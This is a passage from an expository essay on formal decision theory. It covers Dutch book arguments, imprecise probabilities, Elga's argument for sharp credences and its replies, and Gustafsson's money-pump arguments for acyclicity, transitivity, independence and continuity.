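The repair leaves other objections unanswered. It assumes that agents accept every fair or favorable bet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Dutch books points out that they often don't. An incoherent agent may also have good reason to expect a generous opponent. If the opponent makes the agent post prices and will then pick whichever side favors the agent, the agent should post incoherent prices. Coherent agents can also still face other Dutch books, such as Lewis's book against an agent that plans to change its prices in the wrong way. A defender still has to explain why the losses from incoherence matter more than those.

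It is also unclear what "favorable" means for an agent whose beliefs are incoherent. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, describes Cináed, who is 60 per cent confident that it will rain and 20 per cent confident that it won't. Someone offers him £65 for a ticket on which he must pay out £100 if it rains. If his fair price is his confidence times the stake, he values the ticket at £60 and should sell. If he instead weights each result by his confidence in it, as Hedden recommends, he gets

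0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −8

and should refuse.

Hedden's method protects some incoherent agents from sure losses but not others. It prices a ticket that pays one dollar if a claim is true by dividing the agent's confidence in the claim by the sum of its confidence in the claim and in the negation. In *A New Way to Block a Dutch Book Argument*, Wroński (2015) worked out when prices set this way obey the laws of probability. An agent that measures belief on a scale from 0 to 2 is safe, since the division removes the difference in scale. But an agent that believes each of three outcomes to degree 1/3 and each pair of outcomes to degree 1/2 is not. It prices a single outcome at (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2), or 40 cents, and a pair at 60 cents. A bookmaker can sell it tickets on two single outcomes for 80 cents, buy a ticket on that pair from it for 60 cents, and keep 20 cents whichever outcome occurs.

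Pettigrew lets an incoherent agent price bets in either way, and calls its beliefs irrational if they even *permit* a dominated choice. He has good reason not to rely on Hedden's method alone. Suppose Dima and Esther both have zero confidence that it will stay dry tomorrow, but Dima's confidence in rain is 0.01 and Esther's is 0.99. By Hedden's method, both must pay anything up to £100 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains, because neither gives any weight to losing. But surely Dima may refuse to pay £99. The drawback of Pettigrew's approach is its stricter standard, under which an agent can be at fault for a choice that it was permitted to make but never made.

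### An agent that refuses every deal

An agent can avoid every sure loss by turning down every bet, but it would then also turn down sure gains. A useful standard therefore has to cover which bets the agent accepts.

Peter Williams in the 1970s, and later Peter Walley in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, developed a standard of this kind. It starts from *gambles*. A gamble assigns to each state of the world an amount that the agent gains or loses, in units that the agent values equally. The gambles an agent would accept are its *desirable* gambles, and the set of them is coherent if it meets four conditions:

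1. It contains every gamble that gains in every state.
2. It contains no gamble that loses in every state.
3. If it contains a gamble, it also contains that gamble multiplied by any positive number.
4. If it contains two gambles, it also contains their sum.

Stricter versions also require the agent to accept any gamble where it might gain and can't lose, and to refuse any where it might lose and can't gain. These versions would stop the agent in the earlier example from giving away its meteor ticket.

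An agent that refuses every gamble meets conditions 2, 3 and 4. Only condition 1, which requires taking sure gains, excludes it. Under condition 4, two gambles that are acceptable separately are also acceptable together, which is half of the package principle. The converse doesn't hold, because an agent can accept the sum of two gambles but reject each one separately.

Prices are derived from these conditions rather than assumed. An agent's *buying price* for a ticket is the most it would pay, and its *selling price* is the least it would take. The buying price can't be higher than the selling price. If the agent would buy at 60 cents and sell at 50, condition 4 would make it accept both trades together, which condition 2 forbids because together they lose ten cents for certain. The buying price can, however, be much lower than the selling price. The most cautious coherent agent accepts only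 sure gains, so it won't pay anything for a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains, or sell one for less than a dollar.

Part of a theorem De Cooman gives in *Imprecise probabilities* is that the buying price for two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate buying prices, and it can be much more. For example, someone might pay up to 10 cents for a rain ticket and up to 20 cents for a no-rain ticket, but anyone should pay nearly a dollar for the pair.

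### From a range of probabilities to a single one

An agent with different buying and selling prices has *imprecise probabilities*, which a set of probability distributions can represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have their own precise opinion. If the agent accepts a gamble only when every member calculates an average result of zero or more, it meets all four conditions. Its buying price for a gamble is the lowest average that any member calculates, and its selling price is the highest.

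The range narrows to a single probability if, for every gamble, the agent must also accept either that gamble or its reverse. Suppose it would buy a rain ticket at up to 10 cents and sell one at 80 cents or more. At 45 cents it would do neither, which breaks this condition. Any gap between the two prices causes the same problem, so the two prices must be equal, and every gamble then has a fair price.

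These fair prices must obey the laws of probability. A one-dollar ticket can't be worth less than its lowest payout or more than its highest, so its price is never below zero, and a ticket that is certain to pay is worth exactly a dollar. Prices must also be additive, as the tickets on Ada and Ben show. By condition 4, the buying price of the pair is at least the sum of the separate buying prices, and its selling price is at most the sum of the separate selling prices. Buying and selling prices are now equal, so the price of the pair must be exactly the sum. The "Ada or Ben" ticket pays the same as the pair, so it has the same price.

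De Finetti assumed that an agent has one price at which it will both buy and sell a bet. The further condition adds this assumption. Taking sure gains and refusing sure losses doesn't guarantee that an agent has such a price, because it can meet the four original conditions and still refuse both sides of a bet.

An agent can have reasons to refuse both sides of a bet. In Daniel Ellsberg's well-known problem, an urn contains ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would rather bet against red than against blue. If they maximise expected value with a single probability distribution, the first preference implies that they think red is more probable than blue, and the second implies the reverse. But a buyer whose probability for blue runs from 0 to 2/3, and who prices each ticket at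 its lowest expected value, can have both preferences.

| Ticket pays $1 if the marble is | Range of probabilities | Buying price |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 33¢ |
| blue | 0 to 2/3 | 0¢ |
| not red | 2/3 | 67¢ |
| not blue | 1/3 to 1 | 33¢ |

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggested another explanation, that people carry over a suspicion from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet may have rigged it. Some experiments have also found the pattern less often than one might expect from its fame.

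### Elga's certain $5

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, thinks that a perfectly rational agent would have an exact probability even when the evidence seems too odd to support one. In his example, a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. One might give the probability that the next object is toothpaste only as a wide range, such as 10 to 80 per cent.

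His argument supposes that an agent's probability for rain tomorrow ranges from 10 to 80 per cent. Someone offers the agent a "dry bet", which loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 otherwise. Immediately afterwards, whatever the agent decided, someone offers it a "rain bet", which wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 otherwise.

| | Rain | No rain | Average if rain is 10% likely | Average if rain is 80% likely |
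|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry bet | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5.00 |
| Rain bet | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10.00 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |

Every member of the committee approves of the two bets together, so the agent would accept them as a package. But the members disagree about each bet alone. If the agent takes only the bets that they all approve, it can refuse the dry bet, then the rain bet, and miss a certain $5. An agent can therefore accept every sure gain offered as a single package and still miss one when the bets are offered separately.

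An agent can't refuse both parts if it has a single probability for rain and values each extra dollar equally. If x is that probability, the dry bet averages 15 − 25x dollars and the rain bet averages 25x − 10. These add up to 5, so at least one is positive. The same goes for a sure gain split into any finite number of parts, since the averages of the parts must add up to a positive number.

Even this agent doesn't have to take the sure gain. If it thinks rain is 90 per cent likely, it will refuse the dry bet and take the rain bet alone, which is worth $12.50 to it on average. If no rain falls, the agent loses $10 when it could have been sure of gaining $5, but it had a sensible reason to take the risk. Elga therefore claims only that a rational agent must take at least one of the bets, provided that it knows both are coming, its opinion about rain stays the same throughout, and it cares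 only about money and values each dollar equally.

He then asks what rule an agent with imprecise probabilities could follow. If it may do anything some member of the committee approves, it may refuse both bets. It could instead bet according to the midpoint of its range, 45 per cent, and would then take at least one. But it would have to value a $100 toothpaste ticket at exactly $45, when it has a range because the evidence didn't support any exact number.

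The agent might instead narrow its range to fit what it has already done. Refusing the dry bet would cut the range to between 60 and 80 per cent, and the agent would then want the rain bet. Elga objects that the agent would be changing its opinion without new evidence. By the same rule, someone who puts on a rain poncho should become more confident of rain.

The agent could also keep its opinion and plan to take the rain bet if it refuses the dry bet. Elga considers Sally, who cares only about money. This plan requires her to take the rain bet if she has refused the dry bet, but lets her refuse the rain bet if she was never offered the dry one. Her opinion about rain and the sums at stake are the same in both situations, so Elga thinks that rationality can't require different things of her. Defenders of *resolute choice*, who think it can be rational to stick to an earlier plan even when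 one would now choose otherwise, reply that people who keep their plans do better.

### Replies to Elga

Isaac Levi had already considered a similar case and accepted that a rational agent may refuse both bets. Elga admits that he has no further argument against this view, and asks the reader to picture someone refusing both. This does look foolish when the agent knows in advance that both bets will be offered.

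A more ambitious reply is that a cautious agent who looks ahead won't refuse both. The rule called *maximin* is to choose the option whose lowest average is highest. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, sets out the reasoning, starting from the last decision:

1. If the agent has taken the dry bet, adding the rain bet guarantees it $5. Stopping there has a lowest average of −$5, so it would take the rain bet.
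2. If the agent has refused the dry bet, the rain bet has a lowest average of −$7.50. Refusing gives it zero, so it would refuse.
3. Its decision about the dry bet is therefore a choice between a certain $5 and nothing, and it takes the dry bet.

Elga's point about Sally doesn't count against maximin. After refusing the dry bet, an agent that follows this rule treats the rain bet exactly as it would if nobody had offered it anything else. Teddy Seidenfeld pressed this objection on Elga in correspondence, and Sahlin and Weirich made it independently in *Unsharp sharpness*. Elga (2012) conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that maximin escapes his argument.

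Maximin can also require an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, as Seidenfeld showed in 2004. For example, suppose an agent's probability that it rained yesterday in a distant town ranges from 10 to 80 per cent. A friend who has looked up whether it rained tosses a fair coin out of the agent's sight, then offers the agent a ticket for 40 cents that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads. The ticket's expected value is 50 cents under every probability in the agent's set, so the agent wants to buy it.

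But first the friend proposes to reveal whether the coin matches the weather, meaning heads and rain or tails and no rain. If they match, the probability of heads becomes that of rain, 10 to 80 per cent. If they don't, the probability of heads becomes 20 to 90 per cent. Either way, the ticket's lowest average payout is now below its price, and the agent will refuse it. An agent that foresees this would pay the friend any sum under ten cents to keep quiet, which seems at least as strange as refusing both of Elga's bets.

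Mahtani objects that the agent can't look ahead in the way maximin requires. When someone has no precise opinion about rain, their decision to buy a rain ticket at 51 cents is a whim. If the betting slips blow away and the bookmaker returns five minutes later with the same offer, the same person might refuse it. People who can't predict their decision about the rain bet can't take it into account when deciding about the dry bet. Mahtani argues that this instability is characteristic of imprecise probabilities, so a rule that removes it misdescribes the people it was meant to defend.

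This is a good objection to maximin as a description of ordinary bettors, but a less convincing one to maximin as a standard of rationality. An agent that always buys rain tickets below 10 cents, always sells them above 80 and never does either in between is perfectly predictable, but it has no single price for them. That seems reason enough to call its probabilities imprecise.

Other replies question Elga's assumptions. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that these are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's conclusion doesn't follow if an imprecise belief is a case of vagueness. Mahtani thinks that, if someone can answer Elga's argument about Sally, plans or standards that apply to a whole sequence of choices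 could explain why someone who usually bets erratically would still not refuse both bets.

An agent with a single probability still has one clear advantage when the rain bet comes as a surprise, because it will take at least one of the two bets. A maximin agent will already have refused the dry bet, because that bet alone has a lowest average of −$5, and it will then refuse the rain bet too. But an agent that couldn't have known about the rain bet has hardly reasoned badly. It misses the $5 because of its caution, and Elga's argument doesn't show that such caution is irrational.

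### Combinations that people choose

People also miss better combinations when they know all the probabilities. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 150 people to imagine facing two decisions at once and to look at both before answering either.

| Decision | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
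| Gains | $240 for certain | 84% |
| Gains | 25% chance of $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
| Losses | Lose $750 for certain | 13% |
| Losses | 75% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

Of the people asked, 73 per cent played safe with the gains and took a risk with the losses. Adding the sure $240 to each result of the losing gamble gives them a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. Only 3 per cent chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, and so is ten dollars better at the same odds. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two combined gambles to another 86 people, all 86 picked the better one.

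Economists call the popular combination *stochastically dominated*, meaning that for any sum of money, the better combination offers at least as good a chance of ending up with that much or more. The popular combination doesn't necessarily do worse in every state, though. If separate draws settle the two gambles, someone who chose it might be lucky where a person with the better combination was not. If a single draw settled both gambles, so that the same quarter of the outcomes won the $1,000 and escaped the loss, the popular choice would be exactly ten dollars worse in every state.

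The choices in that experiment were hypothetical. The economists Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker repeated it in a laboratory with real money for *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), and 28 per cent of their participants chose a dominated combination. Higher proportions did so in a representative survey that asked about large, hypothetical sums. Rabin and Weizsäcker explain the mistake by *narrow bracketing*, making each decision as if it were the only one, and estimate that 89 per cent of people do it.

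Rabin and Weizsäcker also proved that a person who brackets narrowly, with almost any attitude to risk, will choose a dominated combination from some set of independent decisions. This is true even if they have precise probabilities and judge each gamble alone in a consistent way. The exception is someone whose willingness to take a given gamble never depends on how much money they already have. That person can settle independent gambles one at a time, because the outcome of one doesn't affect their willingness to take another.

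## What do money pumps show about preferences?

Rabin and Weizsäcker's participants lost out because they made each decision as if it were the only one. A money pump also splits a deal into separate offers, but it is meant to work on an agent that knows all of them in advance. If the pump works on such an agent, neither surprise nor a better-informed opponent explains the loss, and the fault may lie in the agent's preferences.

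### Three cups of coffee

Gustafsson illustrates the standard pump with sugar in coffee. A coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when she can't taste a difference she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

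She starts with a one-lump cup, and a barista makes her three offers in turn.

| Offer | She gives up | She gets | Price | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one lump | three lumps | free | $0.00 |
| 2 | three lumps | two lumps | free | $0.00 |
| 3 | two lumps | one lump | 10¢ | $0.10 |

She prefers what she gets each time, but ends up with her original cup and ten cents less. Gustafsson assumes only that anyone who prefers one option to another would give up at least a little to have it, and he doesn't name a sum. If even the smallest coin is too much, the barista can ask her to accept a small chance of losing one.

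### An agent that looks ahead

The drinker might have avoided the loss by using *backward induction*, which means predicting what she would do at the third and last offer and using that prediction to decide about the earlier ones.

1. At the third offer she would be holding two lumps, and she would pay ten cents for one lump.
2. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to one lump less ten cents. Refusing it leaves her with three lumps, which she prefers, so she would refuse.
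3. Accepting the first offer therefore gets her three lumps for good. She prefers that to one lump, so she accepts.

She makes the first trade, which is free, but refuses the second, so she pays nothing. Foresight therefore protects her from the standard pump.

### Pumps that work despite foresight

In 2000, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz published a pump that works on people who reason in this way. His *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (2014) explains that the exploiter has to be persistent. Suppose the barista charges ten cents for every trade and repeats any offer the drinker refuses, making three offers in total. The drinker's result then depends only on how many offers she accepts.

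| Trades she makes | Cup she ends up with | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one lump | $0.00 |
| 1 | three lumps | $0.10 |
| 2 | two lumps | $0.20 |
| 3 | one lump | $0.30 |

We assume that the fees are too small to change her preferences between cups, so she prefers each row to the one above it. She will accept the last offer whatever she has done before, because one more trade moves her down a row. She knows this at the second offer, so she expects accepting to lead to one more trade than refusing, and she accepts. At the first offer, she expects to accept the other two whatever she does now. Accepting therefore leads to three trades and refusing to two, so she accepts, and pays 30 cents in total to end up with the cup she started with.

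This reasoning requires her to trust her later judgement even after a mistake. It implies that refusing the first offer would be irrational, yet she must predict that she would still choose rationally at the other two if she refused. Gustafsson shows that other predictions can stop the pump. In his version, only the trade back to one lump costs anything. Suppose she expects that she would foolishly keep the three lumps if she accepted the first offer, but would trade twice and finish with two if she refused it. She prefers two lumps to three, so she refuses. Given these expectations, accepting would be a mistake, so she predicts foolish behaviour only after a mistake, which seems reasonable.

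Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed the *upfront pump* in 2020 to avoid this problem. The drinker again starts with one lump. The barista first offers to leave her alone if she pays him ten cents. If she refuses, he offers to swap her cup for one with two lumps, and if she refuses that, for one with three. The offers end once she accepts one. The table shows the decision tree, solved from the last offer to the first.

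| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice | What this step assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third: swap for three lumps | three lumps | one lump | accept | Only the options still open to her matter |
| Second: swap for two lumps | two lumps | three lumps, by the third offer | accept | She trusts herself to choose rationally at the third offer |
| First: pay 10¢ to end the dealing | one lump, less 10¢ | two lumps, by the second offer | accept | She trusts herself at the second offer, and she would pay 10¢ to have one lump instead of two |

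She pays ten cents at the start, although she could have kept her cup for nothing by refusing all three offers. The assumption in the top row also applies at the other two offers. Gustafsson calls it *decision-tree separability*. It is the assumption that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.

Because every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the dealing, the drinker never has to trust her judgement after a mistake. Gustafsson proves this by contradiction:

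1. Suppose she could reach the third offer without having made an irrational choice. She would still be rational there and would take three lumps. Refusing two lumps at the second offer would then have been irrational, since she prefers two to three. So she can't reach the third offer without a mistake.
2. Suppose she could reach the second offer without a mistake. By step 1, refusing it would be irrational, so she would take the two lumps. Refusing the first offer would then have been irrational, because she prefers one lump less ten cents to two lumps.
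3. So refusing the first offer is itself the mistake, and she must pay.

The loss can be large. If she would rank the cups the same way after paying a little for each, the barista can add earlier offers: three lumps for ten cents, before that two lumps for ten cents, and before that one lump for twenty cents. She prefers each new first offer to the one after it, so she takes it. Gustafsson extends the series until she pays more than $1,000,000 for her own coffee.

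### Are the preferences to blame?

Isaac Levi objected that someone in this position never chooses a dominated option. At the first offer, the drinker can't make her later self refuse three lumps, so she can't choose to keep her cup for free. She can only choose between having one lump and ten cents less, or having two lumps, and she picks the one she prefers. Levi compared her payment to a tax on her preferences. Rationality doesn't require her to change them to avoid the tax, which would be like deciding that grapes are sour because they are out of reach.

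Rabinowicz replies that we can give her the missing option by letting her settle all the offers in one decision. She could then keep her cup for free, but if she takes the offers one at a time, she still pays. Had she made a single decision, she would never have paid ten cents to end up with the same one-lump cup she already had, so the pump works only on people who decide offer by offer. He concludes that such people have a practical reason to avoid cyclic preferences, since deciding everything at once is often difficult or impossible. In his view, money pumps don't show that cyclic preferences are irrational in themselves.

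Gustafsson thinks that they do show this. He agrees that the first choice is sensible given her preferences, but says she can't rely on herself to keep the cup only because her preferences form a cycle. To conclude that those preferences are irrational, he needs a further principle, that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent to break a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation. He defends it by saying that whether someone is rational can't be a matter of luck, so it doesn't matter that few people will ever meet such a barista. Someone who judges preferences by how well they serve people in the situations they actually meet will not accept this.

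Arif Ahmed suggested a way for the drinker to keep her cyclic preferences. She should avoid, where she can, any option that might lead to a result she wouldn't have picked from the full menu. She would never pick one lump with a loss of ten cents when she could have one lump free, so she turns down the first offer. Gustafsson responded with a pump that this rule doesn't prevent. A die will decide which of the three cups she gets, with equal chances. Before the roll, the barista offers to propose no trades if she pays him ten cents. If she refuses, he will wait for the result and offer her the cup she prefers to the one she got, for twenty cents: three lumps for one, one for two, or two for three. She would accept in every case, which would leave her with the same chance of each cup as before, but twenty cents poorer. Paying ten cents at the start is better, and Ahmed's rule doesn't forbid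 it, because refusing also leads to a result she wouldn't have picked from the full menu.

### From cycles to transitivity

These pumps support *acyclicity*, which forbids any cycle in which the agent prefers each option to the next. Transitivity is a stronger condition. Suppose another coffee drinker cares only about taste. He is indifferent between one lump and two and between two and three, but he prefers three to one. His preferences don't form a cycle, because two of the three comparisons are ties. But they violate transitivity, because he finds one lump at least as good as two, and two at least as good as three, but doesn't find one at least as good as three.

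He can avoid the upfront pump. Suppose he starts with three lumps, and the barista offers first to leave him alone for ten cents, then to swap his cup for one with one lump, and finally to swap it for one with two. If he reaches the last offer, he might keep three lumps or take two. He likes two lumps at least as much as one and prefers three to one, so he refuses the one-lump cup. He can then refuse to pay as well.

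To get from acyclicity to transitivity, Gustafsson uses small payments to break the ties:

1. The drinker prefers three lumps to one, so he still prefers three lumps less two cents to one lump.
2. He is indifferent between two lumps and three, so he prefers two lumps to three lumps less two cents. Even two lumps less one cent is better.
3. He is indifferent between one lump and two, so he prefers one lump to two lumps less one cent.

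He now prefers one lump to two lumps minus one cent, two lumps minus one cent to three lumps minus two cents, and three lumps minus two cents to one lump. These preferences form a cycle, and the upfront pump works on them.

Steps 2 and 3 assume that any payment, however small, breaks a tie. That is a special case of transitivity, and people who reject transitivity may reject it too. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar. Gustafsson replies that such an "indifference" behaves like a preferential gap, and that a version of his money pump for completeness applies to it. His case for transitivity already relies on completeness, which he needs to rule out agents that can't compare the first option with the last.

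He also has an argument that doesn't use tie-breaking. A die decides which cup the drinker gets.

| Die shows | Gamble X | Gamble Y | Gamble Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| 3 or 4 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| 5 or 6 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

If the die shows 1 or 2, gamble X gives him a cup he prefers to the one he would get from Y. Otherwise, he likes the two cups equally. Suppose he follows the rule of preferring any gamble that is better in one event and at least as good in the rest. Then he must prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which is a cycle. But all three gambles give him each cup with a probability of one third. Someone who thinks that only the probability of getting each cup matters will be indifferent between the gambles and will reject the rule, at least for people whose preferences aren't transitive.

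### A pump for independence

Many people seem to violate independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportion, shouldn't change which of the two is preferred. Suppose an agent prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because it doesn't want to risk getting nothing. It also prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, because it now risks getting nothing either way and would rather try for the larger prize. The second pair is the first pair with a 1/3 chance of nothing mixed into each option.

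Gustafsson's pump fits these numbers. The agent holds a gamble that pays nothing if a die shows 1 or 2. If the die shows anything else, a coin toss decides whether it gets $3 million or nothing. A trader makes two offers:

- Before the die is thrown, he will leave the agent alone for $100.
- If the agent refuses and the die shows 3 or more, he will swap the coin toss for a certain $1 million.

The agent would take the certain million at the second offer, so refusing the first offer amounts to taking a 2/3 chance of $1 million. The agent prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to that, even after paying $100, so it pays.

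| Result | Refuses both offers | Pays $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Die shows 1 or 2 | $0 | −$100 |
| Die shows 3 or more, coin wins | $3,000,000 | $2,999,900 |
| Die shows 3 or more, coin loses | $0 | −$100 |

The agent does worse in every state than if it had refused both offers. This pump requires decision-tree separability and an agent that trusts its own later choice, but it does not require completeness or transitivity.

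Gustafsson does need those two axioms for the full version of independence. An agent might prefer the certain million to the even chance of $3 million but be indifferent between the two mixtures. These preferences violate independence without exposing the agent to the pump. If we take a dollar off the million, the agent still prefers the certain $999,999 to the even chance of $3 million. But it should now prefer a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $999,999, so the pump works again.

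The economist Maurice Allais posed the best-known challenge to independence. Many people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2, and lottery 4 to lottery 3.

| Lottery | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Lotteries 1 and 2 differ from 3 and 4 only in the last column, where both members of each pair give the same prize. Suppose someone with these preferences will get lottery 3 if a fair coin lands heads and lottery 2 if it lands tails. After the toss, they would pay $200 to swap lottery 3 for lottery 4, or lottery 2 for lottery 1. But before the toss, planning to make both swaps doesn't change their overall chances, which are 5 per cent for $5 million, 50 per cent for $1 million and 45 per cent for nothing either way. They would therefore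 pay a trader $100 at the start not to offer the swaps.

A similar pump works on people with the usual preferences in Ellsberg's problem. They start with a bet against blue if a coin lands heads and on blue if it lands tails. They would pay to swap it for a bet against red on heads and on red on tails, although both bets have an even chance of winning regardless of what the urn contains.

Lara Buchak, who defends Allais's preferences, accepts that a higher chance of better prizes is always preferable, so she can't object to that part of the argument. She would do better to reply, as Levi does, that before the toss the agent can't guarantee that it will refuse to swap afterwards.

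### Why continuity is different

Someone who would refuse even the tiniest risk of death for a second candy bar violates continuity. Suppose this person holds a gamble that gives them two candy bars but carries a one-in-a-billion risk of death. They would pay ten cents to remove the risk, because they prefer two bars less ten cents to one bar, and one bar to the gamble. They would pay the same ten cents if the risk were one in a trillion or smaller, so the seller gets a fixed sum for giving up almost nothing. However small the risk is, though, the buyer never suffers a sure loss, because in one possible state they would have died without the trade and now live.

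The threat of a sure loss can't show that every violation of continuity is irrational, because some preferences violate continuity, satisfy the other three axioms and can't lead to a sure loss. Gustafsson cites an example from Kacper Kowalczyk, in which gambles are ranked by the chance of the worst outcome, then by the chance of the next worst, and so on. Gustafsson therefore adds a principle that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of getting anything in return, and he concedes that this may be less plausible than the ban on sure losses. The principle also seems to assume that nothing matters infinitely more than anything else. Someone who thinks death is infinitely worse than losing ten cents gets something they value when they pay ten cents for a tiny reduction in their risk of death. Gustafsson answers that such a person should pay any finite sum for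 that reduction, which he regards as fanatical. He may be right, but this doesn't show that the person gets nothing for their money.

### Sticking to a plan

Edward McClennen's resolute choice would let the coffee drinker keep her cyclic preferences without losing money. She plans to refuse all three offers in the upfront pump and then does so. Rabinowicz interprets McClennen as seeing this plan as a reasonable compromise between the drinker's earlier and later selves that benefits them all.

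Gustafsson considers the third offer, when she has a cup with one lump and would rather have three. If she refuses, she acts against what she prefers after taking everything she cares about into account, and he thinks that is irrational. She made the plan so that she could avoid paying ten cents, but the barista is now offering her a cup she prefers for free.

Perhaps the plan changes her preference, so that she no longer wants three lumps. Gustafsson says she has then given up her cyclic preferences to escape the pump, which is the change the argument is meant to support. He takes the same view of the finding that real people don't let anyone pump them indefinitely. If they stop by revising their preferences, they have made that change too.

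The plan might instead make her unable to accept the later offers, as the ropes kept Odysseus from steering towards the Sirens. But the original problem doesn't include the option of binding herself this way. If we add it, we can also make it cost more than the barista charges.

Gustafsson's objection to acting against one's preferences depends on decision-tree separability, because it judges the third choice without regard to the plan. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a critical response to his book, rejects that assumption. It claims that in some decision problems an agent succeeds only by taking account of branches the agent can no longer reach, but it doesn't work through an example. The upfront pump may provide one. Two people with the same cyclic preferences face the same barista, and the resolute one keeps her cup for free while the other pays ten cents for hers. If rationality means serving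 one's preferences as well as possible over the whole series of offers, it is odd to call the resolute drinker irrational. To call her irrational, Gustafsson has to hold that rationality applies to each choice separately.

### Describing the outcomes differently

The drinker could also deny that her last cup is the same as her first. She prefers paying ten cents for one lump to having two lumps, but she may prefer two lumps to paying ten cents for one lump that she could have had for free. She would then refuse to pay at the start.

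Sometimes preferences seem cyclic only because the outcomes are described too coarsely. In an example from John Broome, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He may feel that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. If so, staying at home is a different outcome in each comparison, and his preferences are not cyclic. *On Money-Pump Arguments* gives a similar example of someone who pays to travel from city to city and back to where they started, but who may have wanted the journey itself.

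But if any difference between outcomes is enough to make them distinct, no series of choices can be inconsistent. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. It may be rational to care about cowardice, but he argues that it isn't rational to care, for its own sake, about having been pumped. Once the drinker can no longer keep her cup for free, that opportunity is a sunk cost. Even at the first offer, she can predict that she won't keep the cup for free, so she should already regard the opportunity as lost.

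An example from Mark Machina seems to show that lost opportunities can matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat fairly" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets it unfairly".

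That seems correct, but it makes Gustafsson's position on the coffee harder to defend. If a mother may care how her daughter came to have a treat, it's unclear why the drinker may not care how she came to be ten cents poorer. Gustafsson admits that he is restricting what people can rationally want, which purely formal decision theory doesn't do. Someone who would accept a slightly worse cup to avoid being taken advantage of doesn't seem obviously irrational.

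### Refusing to trade

A money pump also works only if the agent acts on its preferences. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, another post on the M-Phi blog, argues that no account of the link between preferring and trading makes the argument work. Someone who prefers one cup to another normally hopes for it, intends to choose it, and is willing to pay for it. But they could hope for it and intend to choose it without being willing to pay, and we would still call that a preference, so having a preference doesn't guarantee that the agent will trade on it.

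The post raises two problems for the case where a preference makes a trade very likely but not certain. The first is that a long series of trades may rarely run to the end. A Dutch book that needs 1,000 bets, each 99 per cent likely, would succeed less than once in 20,000 attempts. This matters less for money pumps, which can be short. At the same rate, three trades would all go through 97 per cent of the time, and the upfront pump needs only one. The second problem is more serious. The fault might lie in how the agent responds to its preferences and not in the preferences themselves, just as we would blame the response and not the love if falling in love made someone eat mud for a week.

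Gustafsson's version avoids this, because it concerns which trades rationality *requires*. The post objects that this version defeats itself. If cyclic preferences are irrational, the drinker ought to correct them instead of acting on them, so rationality never required her to trade. But we can read the argument as a proof by contradiction. Suppose her preferences are rational. Then she ought to act on them, and acting on them makes her pay for what she could have kept for free. If that is irrational, her preferences are not rational after all. This doesn't imply that she should keep trading once she knows that her preferences are faulty. The doubts already raised about the other premises, such as decision-tree separability, still apply.

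### An endless series of offers

The remaining objection is that even an agent with coherent preferences can be money-pumped. Suppose a trader offers an agent a dollar, then another, and so on without end. The agent can stop whenever it likes and keep the money, but if it accepts every offer, it must give everything back and pay a dollar more. At each step, taking another dollar looks better than stopping. An agent that always takes it loses a dollar for sure, even though it only prefers more money to less, as many expected-utility maximisers do. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne hold that an agent that can't bind itself to a plan or influence its later choices is rationally required to accept every offer.

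Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require the agent to accept every offer. If it did, an agent with foresight would predict at the first offer that it would accept all the rest and end up a dollar poorer. Refusing the first offer would then be better, which contradicts the claim that the agent must accept it. Using a slightly stronger form of backward induction, he argues that accepting every offer isn't even permissible.

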